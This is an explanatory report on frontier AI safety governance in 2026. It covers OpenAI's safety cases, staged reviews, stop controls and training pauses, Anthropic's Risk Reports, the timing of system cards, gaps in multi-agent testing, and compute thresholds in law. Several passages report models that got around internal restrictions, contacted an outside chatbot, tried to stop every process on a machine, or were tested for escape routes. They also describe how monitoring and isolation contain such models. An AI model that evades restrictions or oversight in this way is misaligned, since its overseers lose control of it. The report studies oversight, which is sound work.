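On the same day, OpenAI proposed a similar check for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents, called safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. On paper, this gives a head of safety more power over a training run than the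 Safety Advisory Group has over a release, since leadership can overrule the group. But OpenAI had only begun to put these guidelines into practice and expected them to change.

One of the guidelines covers more than the model under review. OpenAI wants to be able to trace everything a misaligned model has been used for, such as producing training data or grading other models' answers. Otherwise, that model's faults could pass into another model that was assessed separately.

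OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brought the new arrangements together. A model now goes through three stages, and OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next. In the research stage, the company assumes that it can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so it depends on isolation and monitoring. Frontier training has no internet connection, and OpenAI sets teams of its strongest models to look for ways out.

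The second stage is use by staff. OpenAI treats this step as a large increase in danger because the model can now reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before it begins, staff test whether the model tries to get around security limits. They also replay records of real internal coding work to see how the model behaves. The last stage is public release, which comes with more tests and a system card. For the most capable models, outsiders also run tests, and staff review the alerts that monitoring raised during internal use.

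OpenAI also built a central control room that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the machines that run the models, so it can stop a program even if the researcher didn't include an off switch. If the control room fails, frontier models in research jobs also stop producing output.

| OpenAI's step in 2026 | What prompted it | What it acted on |
|---|---|---|
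| Two-week training pause, disclosed in August | The July break-in and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | The company's activity |
| Astra rated Critical, 1 September | Tests of its hacking ability | One model |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | An agent's contact with an outside chatbot | The company's activity |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, 28 September | Poor results in alignment tests | One model |
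| Reviews between stages, described in November | A planned move to wider use | One model and its safeguards |
| Central stop control, described in November | Any order to stop | The company's activity |

The two kinds of step overlap in practice. OpenAI often uses a model's abilities to decide which activities need control. Its August monitoring rules, for instance, applied to training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. But once a rule applies, it covers what is running, on which machines and with what access, regardless of how many agents are involved. OpenAI's research can involve very many, and the company mentions a project in which 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

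These events are evidence that the product calendar is not the full explanation. OpenAI twice interrupted its most valuable work because of new evidence about risk, when no launch required a decision. It also acted on systems that it fully controls and would have to answer for, as we would expect if the accountability explanation is right. However, it extended its monitoring only after the July break-in, although it had already recognised in its framework that a Critical model could be dangerous during development. Before July, it seems to have done this work mainly where a model was approaching release or where it expected trouble.

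OpenAI has also let outsiders look at more than the finished model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company, assessing its safeguards and monitoring as well as its models' alignment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

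None of these reviews works unless employees report bad news, because a veto is of little use if the person holding it doesn't hear about the problem. Researchers' concerns helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, and less than two weeks later OpenAI fired three of its safety staff. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that its handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

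### Anthropic's change of unit

Anthropic changed its reporting more than its testing. The first version of its policy, from 2023, applied the term "AI Safety Level" to both models and the protections they needed. The second version, from October 2024, applied it only to the protections. Models with certain abilities, such as giving serious help with biological weapons, needed stronger protections. Staff wrote a Capability Report on what a model could do and a Safeguards Report on its protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the basic promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

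Even then, some testing ran on a fixed schedule instead of being tied to launches. The first version of Anthropic's policy required an assessment every three months. Anthropic lengthened this to six because the short interval had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. It also admitted that one round was three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

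By early 2026 the thresholds had become hard to apply. In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by that one model, as it had promised for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

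Version 3 followed two weeks later, on 24 February, and introduced Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months rather than one for each release. Each report covers the publicly released models, as well as internal models whose risks from dangerous misalignment and the automation of research go well beyond those in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically. In each report, Anthropic must state the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also say whether its decisions to use such models internally between reports still seem reasonable.

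The policy still requires Anthropic to give evidence and describe safeguards for every model in the report, though Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it explains why. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

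The August 2026 report had a cut-off date of 15 July. A modest upgrade released on 20 July, for example, would have had a system card at launch but might not have appeared in a Risk Report until as late as February 2027. A much more capable model released the same day would have needed its own analysis straight away. Anthropic itself decides whether a new model counts as much more capable.

Risk Reports still don't assess the company as a whole. They must address, among other dangers, an AI system interfering with the training of its successors, which a test of any one model alone could easily miss. But the policy doesn't separately require the company to test how its models behave together. A Risk Report could therefore contain sound evidence about each of ten models but very little about how they behave when they work on the same task.

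Anthropic's main explanation for version 3 is a collective-action problem, in which parties acting separately get a worse result than they could by acting together. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build protections while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

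The collective-action argument explains why Anthropic weakened its promise, but not why it started reporting on many models at once, since a company could make conditional promises about one model at a time. Anthropic says it chose the timetable because it wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months. The argument is still relevant to the choice between risk and accountability. Anthropic explicitly says that the danger comes from the whole industry, yet it limits its firm commitments to what one company can deliver.

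Critics worried about losing the fixed thresholds. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time magazine in February 2026 that the change could have a "frog-boiling" effect, with danger rising slowly and no single moment that sets off an alarm. When a threshold is attached to one model, someone at least has to say whether the model has crossed it. A report on many models every few months can describe a small increase in risk each time, and each increase may look acceptable compared with the last. Version 3 keeps some thresholds and the separate analyses of much more capable models, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

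The new promises are also hard to enforce. Anthropic says it will delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI and can't yet make a strong case that the catastrophic risks are contained. It makes a similar promise if all its relevant competitors have strong protections. But it admits that it often won't know whether either condition is met. If every developer made its caution conditional on what the others do, they could all carry on even if each wanted everyone to stop. In Anthropic's defence, a company that expects to break an unconditional promise under pressure does better to say so beforehand, and the policy still allows it to pause at any time.

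OpenAI's pauses are some evidence on this dispute. The company twice stopped important work on its own and was still releasing leading models in November, so a developer can pause briefly without losing its place among the leaders. But one pause in training lasted about two weeks and the other eleven days. Anthropic's argument is about a developer that stops for as long as safety requires while its competitors keep going, which no leading developer has tried.

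## Product launches and the timing of safety assessment

Stopping for safety is expensive because the model under review is usually also a product that customers are waiting for. Developers mostly sell named models rather than a single service that changes a little every day, like a search engine. A business that builds software on a model needs it to behave the same way next month, so it wants to pick a version and keep it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept them available for the time being to firms that use the API.

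A named model can have a launch date, a price and benchmark scores, and its system card comes out alongside them, as with Fable 5.2. Free Systems' website *Model Cards* compares system cards and presents 28 of them as trading cards, each with a release month and scores.

An ability that helps sell a model can also make it dangerous. On 28 October 2026, Kavukcuoglu advertised the "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" of Google's new model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Google assessed cybersecurity as one of three kinds of misuse in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers another model in the same family. A developer therefore needs some of the same measurements for its sales page and its risk assessment at about the same time.

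### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a more capable model. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) attributed the claim to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers.

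Two other complaints were more specific. One was that OpenAI had promised to test how dangerous someone could make its models by fine-tuning them, or training them further on specialised data, but had done this only with older, weaker models. The other was that some tests used checkpoints, or training snapshots, instead of the version that customers received.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI released o3 with a system card after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. In these replies, OpenAI defended the quality of the tests more than their length. Automation works well for tests with thousands of questions that have known answers, but it helps less when outside experts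 need time to explore a model or when staff have to train a special version.

OpenAI could hardly have returned to six months of testing per model without releasing fewer models or testing several at once. In Free Systems' index, GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026, with three other models in between. Six months of testing for GPT-5.5 would have had to start before GPT-5.1 was released.

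Safety assessment can take weeks. In 2026, OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. Governments have also delayed some launches. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. The public launch followed on 9 July.

Testers can save time by comparing a new model with its predecessor. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) concludes that the model, with its safeguards, does not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations of models". Comparison is a good way to find what has got worse. Given standing instructions that encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of xAI's tests, up from 16% for Grok 4, which xAI attributes to the newer model following instructions better. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of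 New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, was also worse than its predecessor in two areas.

But comparing a new model with an earlier one can't show that the earlier one was safe enough, and it allows the slow build-up of risk that METR's Chris Painter feared. If each of nine successive releases raised a particular risk by 5%, that risk would be about 55% higher in the ninth release than in the original model.

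### A missing card and a late one

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A company spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). The company reasoned that its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks.

The argument that a weaker model doesn't need a safety document has some merit if the danger is in the model, because a weaker model gives an attacker little that a stronger one doesn't already offer. But a model that is weaker on most benchmarks may still be better at some dangerous task, or more willing to help with it. OpenAI's launch page announced that human graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. The company had compared the model with an older one when selling it, but with its strongest ones when deciding whether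 it needed a safety document. By launch, the public had already been able to use the model for two weeks under the codename Quasar, as the blogger Simon Willison noted.

A month later OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. It also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for its internal test results, and promised to publish them more often, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

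Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until three weeks later. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the six-page card "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "no exception".

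Both sides could be right about the facts, because Google was talking mainly about whether it had tested the model, and the lawmakers about when the public could read the results. They also disagreed about when the results were due. Google promised in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after general availability, when a product stops being a preview. The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can first use a model. A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the preview.

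Google's documents have since become much longer. The safety report for Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long and has sections on outside testing for each kind of misuse. Google released Argon in stages. According to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026), the company first showed it to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026. On 13 October, Google published a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and updated the model card. A few partners had access before then, but a closed trial isn't a public release under the lawmakers' definition.

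Some of the public seems to have had access to Grok 4.20 before xAI published its model card. The card, dated 7 April 2026, describes the model as already available through xAI's apps. It gives no launch date, so the card alone doesn't show how long users had the model before the card was published, if at all.

### Which versions count as new

If assessment follows releases, someone has to decide what counts as a release. Developers have handled similar changes in quite different ways.

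Google DeepMind built Gemini 3.8 Flash on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had its own model card, and still published a full card for the new model, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, by contrast, lists GPT-6.1 Terra under an addendum to GPT-6 Astra's card, despite the model's new name and number. GPT-6 Luna also received an addendum, for an update dated 29 October 2026 that did not change its name. A mode of an existing product can also get its own card, as in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

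| Change | Same name as before? | Where the developer described it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No | Launch page, with no separate system card |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | No | Its own card |
| New personality for GPT-5.2 Instant, January 2026 | Yes | Release notes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | No | Its own card |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, autumn 2026 | No | Addendum to another model's card |
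| GPT-6 Luna update, October 2026 | Yes | Addendum to its own card |

OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's personality by rewriting its standing instructions, without needing to change the weights. The Grok figures show that instructions can matter a good deal, at least when someone writes them to encourage misuse, so someone who thinks the risk is in the weights, and sees no reason to test again, could miss their effects. A friendlier tone is a much smaller change, but it could still affect how attached users become to a chatbot.

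An addendum is a reasonable way to handle frequent small changes, since repeating every test for every update would waste time that testers could spend on something new. But it relies on earlier work still being valid. The developer decides how much testing to repeat and what to call the model, and a customer can't easily tell from the name how much has changed. Governments have their own criteria for when a changed model counts as new, which may not match a company's version numbers.

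### Products made of several models or agents

Some products send each question to one of several models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes GPT-5.1 Auto, which chooses between a quick model and a slower one so that most users never have to. The addendum gives updated safety scores for the two models and refers to the GPT-5 card for most of the safeguards. OpenAI had also widened its standard tests to cover emotional reliance on ChatGPT and signs of psychosis or mania.

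Good scores for both models don't guarantee a good score for the service. Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests, half of them short and half long. The quick model wrongly answers four short ones and no long ones, while the slow model wrongly answers four long ones and no short ones, so each fails 4% of the time. If the router sends short requests to the quick model and long ones to the slow model, as a designer might well choose, the service wrongly answers all eight. With the opposite rule, it would answer none. The router therefore needs its own test, which OpenAI could run because it controls the router and both models.

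Other products use several agents to answer one question. Customers can use Grok 4.20 with one agent or with many, and xAI says that it evaluated both versions and that results are for a single agent unless stated otherwise. Of the 25 measures in the card's results tables, only six have a figure for the many-agent version. The two versions mostly score alike on those six, although the many-agent version is worse at judging how likely its answers are to be right. It has no figures for any of the tests of hacking and biological knowledge, or for the two tests in which the model uses tools on malicious tasks or faces hidden instructions from an attacker. xAI says it left out the honesty test because the test interferes with the instructions given to each agent.

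Meta covered its many-agent product in a separate document, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, published on 3 June 2026. It treated the whole arrangement as "a single model configuration" and tested it with the safeguards of the Meta AI chat service. Meta ran only the tests it thought most relevant and compared the results with those of ordinary Muse Spark. The many-agent version scored higher on questions about laboratory protocols (93.7% against 87.3%) and refused slightly fewer hazardous biology requests (95.4% against 98.0%). Meta concluded that the overall level of risk was unchanged.

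Meta did not repeat its tests of hacking with tools on the many-agent version. It assumed that this version would do about as well as the original, because the chat service doesn't offer users those tools and because it expected the extra agents to add little when both versions produced the same amount of text. The report is therefore close to a system assessment, although it is written in terms of models. A version with tools would need new tests, and Meta says it will complete one part of its biological and chemical assessment only when a future deployment requires it.

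The accountability explanation predicts what Meta did, since Meta controls all the agents and sells them as one product. It fits xAI less well, because xAI also controlled all its agents but tested mainly one.

A customer can also combine models from different vendors, and the published documents give very little help in assessing those combinations. Meta's report includes rival models only as scores for comparison. On the same hazardous biology requests, Meta found that Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 61.5%. If a customer's software sends requests to one model and forwards any it refuses to the other, the combination refuses only what both models refuse, which is at most 61.5%, whichever goes first. A buyer who read only the stricter model's card would overestimate how often the combination refuses. Only the buyer knows about the forwarding rule, so neither vendor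 could have tested it before launch.

### Harms before and after a launch

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) argues that launch is the wrong moment to concentrate on, and objects to the usual sequence of building a product, evaluating it and then letting people use it. A faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road, but an advanced AI system could escape or do damage while it is still in development. It might also behave well in tests and differently afterwards. OpenAI's July 2026 break-in, which involved models in an internal test, is the kind of pre-launch event Korzekwa warned about. Korzekwa accepts that rules like those for product safety could still be part of a good policy.

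Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* focuses more on harms that build up after launch. If smartphones have harmed teenagers' mental health, which is disputed, the harm came from millions of phones and many apps together, and no review of the first iPhone would have prevented it. The 20,000 purchasing agents built on developer A's model would pose the same problem for a review done before launch.

Leicht also points out that a developer in a race may release an unsafe product and accept the consequences. This is the most worrying version of the commercial explanation, because competition would then determine how much testing is enough. The reports about o3 are consistent with it, though better tools could also explain the shorter tests, as OpenAI said.

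### Safety work outside the launch calendar

OpenAI gave up a planned October launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a release date doesn't always override other concerns. GPT-4.1 poses a different problem for the commercial explanation. It was a paid product with a launch page and benchmark scores, so on that explanation it should have had a system card, but OpenAI didn't publish one because it thought the model wasn't at the frontier.

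Some safety assessments are not tied to a product launch. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that had got around its restrictions, tested a new monitoring system, and then decided to allow staff limited access again. It also published examples of less serious incidents, including one in which the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 also covered an unreleased model, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) identified as Model 2.

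Like OpenAI's pauses in training, these cases show that launches don't explain all safety work, but they are weaker evidence about older products. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page recently listed eight documents, all about new or updated products, judging by their titles. A product launch could not explain a retest of an unchanged model, but none of the documents appears to be one.

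## How compute thresholds pick out single models

A developer can choose what to call an update and whether to give it a system card. Lawmakers need a test that depends less on the developer's opinion, and most have chosen training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. In the EU, the strictest duties for models begin above 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

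### Two calculations

For a common type of large language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each parameter, predicting a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more, which gives the six.

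Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than three times the EU's threshold but about a third of California's, so the model can face the EU's strictest rules for models and fall outside California's law.

A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. In the Commission's example, a small model took 370,000 hours of chip time. At half the chips' top speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

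Suppose a company trains one hundred smaller models, each with 70 billion parameters, on 12 trillion tokens apiece. Each model takes about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, half the EU's threshold. Together they take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times California's threshold, but no single model reaches either threshold.

The company would have to train each model from scratch, because the Commission treats everything a developer derives from one large initial training run as the same model. The Commission also adds up the compute when a developer merges the weights of several models. Merging three of the hundred would produce a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold. But if the company ran all hundred as agents that worked together, the count for each would stay at 5 × 10^24.

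### From the 2023 order to the 2026 amendments

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, brought the 10^26 figure into US policy. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order had two definitions. The broad one described models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The other, a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote detailed criteria, applied reporting duties to any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order also had a threshold for data centres, based on how many operations they could perform per second. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as Caputo notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025).

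When Biden signed the order, no model on the market had passed 10^26. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025.

Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, the European Commission normally counts a model as "general-purpose", which brings some basic duties, if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can produce language, or images or video from text. All hundred models in the example would qualify. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the abilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to a Commission question-and-answer page. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third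 would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

California's legislature tried a different combination in a 2024 bill, SB 1047. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test would have covered efficient models trained with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

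Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers have some duties, but only large ones must publish and follow a safety framework.

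Legislators added the revenue test while amending the bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis proposed a threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law set it at $500 million. Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered, according to a later Assembly analysis. Instead, a state department will recommend changes to the legislature each year, starting by January 2027.

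New York's RAISE Act originally used a broader definition. It covered models that cost more than $100 million in compute, and smaller "distilled" models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, if they cost more than $5 million. A developer counted as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for its frontier models, according to a summary on JD Supra. In March 2026 the state replaced this with California's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that developers now count as large if their revenue is above $500 million. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that it doesn't cover companies that only use other developers' models or build on them, which would exclude both the hardware chain and the wholesaler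 in the earlier example.

Illinois followed with its own AI safety law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's definitions match California's, as do those in the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill.

| Law | Status | Which models | Extra test for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | Over 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological data | None |
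| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | None |
| California SB 1047, final version | Vetoed in 2024 | Over 10^26 and over $100 million in compute | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the fuller duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Over 10^26 | Same as California |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed in July 2026 | Over 10^26 | Same as California |

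The EU may still change its threshold. France and Germany have pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). The Commission can change the figure without a new law, and an internal note listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April 2026 it hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

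### Why regulators like compute

Compute is one of the few things developers can know about a model before it exists, because they have to reserve chips and plan the training data months ahead. They can't test a model for biological knowledge, for example, until it has been trained. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

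Compute is also a rough guide to a model's ability, as the power law linking compute to prediction error suggests. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, noted that the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold spares small developers. Caputo adds that large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments can track without relying on what companies tell them.

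Legislators gave weight to these practical advantages in SB 53. The state department that reviews the law's definitions must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consider recent scientific evidence, but the law doesn't require it to measure how well compute predicts catastrophic harm.

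That prediction can fail at either of two steps. *Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for a model's abilities, which are a proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say that no research shows that models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. They report that most supporters of SB 1047 defended the figure as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

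### What goes into the total

The formula is easy to apply to a model trained once on a fixed body of text. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several features of modern training that make total training compute harder to define. Developers generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models. Training runs crash and restart from an earlier snapshot. Future models may keep learning while customers use them. And a model above the threshold might produce a better design for its successor, so that the developer could train the successor with much less compute.

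The Commission published its guidelines 11 days after their paper, which settle some of the questions. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. This must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even text they discard. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers can leave out compute used for safety testing, exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data.

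These rules can determine whether a model crosses the EU's threshold. Suppose a developer uses the 400-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens and picks the best of them for training one of its 70-billion-parameter models. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP. This raises the smaller model's total from 5 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. If the developer put all 10 trillion tokens online, it would not have to count the compute used to generate them, because the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data. The total would fall back to 5 × 10^24 FLOP without any change to the model. The developer would not count the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model in either case.

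An industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, objected to counting any of the compute used to generate synthetic data, partly because much of that data never reaches the final training set. The Commission answers that the developer could not have chosen the best samples without generating the rest.

The guidelines also allow an error of 30% in either direction. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

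Continual learning would mostly affect when a model crosses the threshold. The Commission expects developers to keep tracking compute after launch, so a model that kept learning could cross it while already on sale. The guidelines are less clear about automated research. They exempt compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", which leaves open how developers should treat compute when an AI system learns the lessons.

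Under California's SB 53, developers must count the compute used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same formula. Neither text mentions synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that states with identical thresholds might count compute differently, so that one state's law covered a model and another's did not. This is less likely because New York copied California's wording, though regulators could still interpret the same words differently.

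### Capable models under the line

Even a perfect count of training compute would miss some capable models. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in the same month that OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models by reasoning for longer before it answered. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects. A training threshold also leaves out gains that come from outside the model, such as letting it run for longer.

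In a January 2025 paper, Caputo expected this to get worse. He cited reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest large training runs, and warned that laws built around such runs could become less effective just as new methods made AI more dangerous. But developers have not stopped doing very large runs. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore miss an efficient small model while covering dozens of large ones that are no longer near the frontier. Each large model covered would create paperwork for its developer and take up the time of regulators who have few technical staff.

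A legal threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. Toner and Fist compare it to the rule that US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. An AI company could similarly generate data in a way that doesn't count toward the threshold, or stop training just below it. This would probably be a bad choice for a developer competing to have the best model, since a weaker model could cost it far more than the paperwork. A company whose model would be only slightly above the threshold has more reason to try it.

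### A first filter

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of these objections. Toner and Fist never expected compute to be a complete definition. They suggested combining it with other evidence, either by setting a high threshold and adding models below it that deserve attention, or by setting a low threshold and exempting harmless models above it.

The EU allows exceptions to its compute threshold in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold can use benchmark results and design details to argue that it is far from the most advanced, but the developer bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria include the number of users, which can't be measured from the model's weights. An efficient model like o3-mini could therefore, in principle, come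 under the EU's strict rules if the Commission identified and designated it.

The American state laws don't have this second stage, so the threshold is their only filter for models. Calling it a first filter is a good defence of the EU's law, but not of theirs. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is outside SB 53, however dangerous it turns out to be, until the legislature changes the law. California considered two ways around this, the performance test in the early version of SB 1047 and the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53, but removed both. New York also removed its rule for distilled models.

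Replacing compute with something better is also hard. Maldonado wants a federal body to write a definition based on dangerous abilities and update it regularly. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would work yet, because experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Such abilities would also tend to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose compute thresholds, but they accept that nobody has found a property of models that predicts danger better.

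### Why lawmakers count each model separately

Compute is convenient to count, which explains why lawmakers chose it but doesn't fully explain why they count it for each model. Regulators could instead add up all the compute a company uses in a year, and then nobody would have to decide which model a failed experiment or a batch of synthetic text belonged to. Lawmakers also knew of units other than the single model. The 2023 order included a threshold for data centres, and New York's original test added up a developer's spending on all its frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies that spend heavily on AI research.

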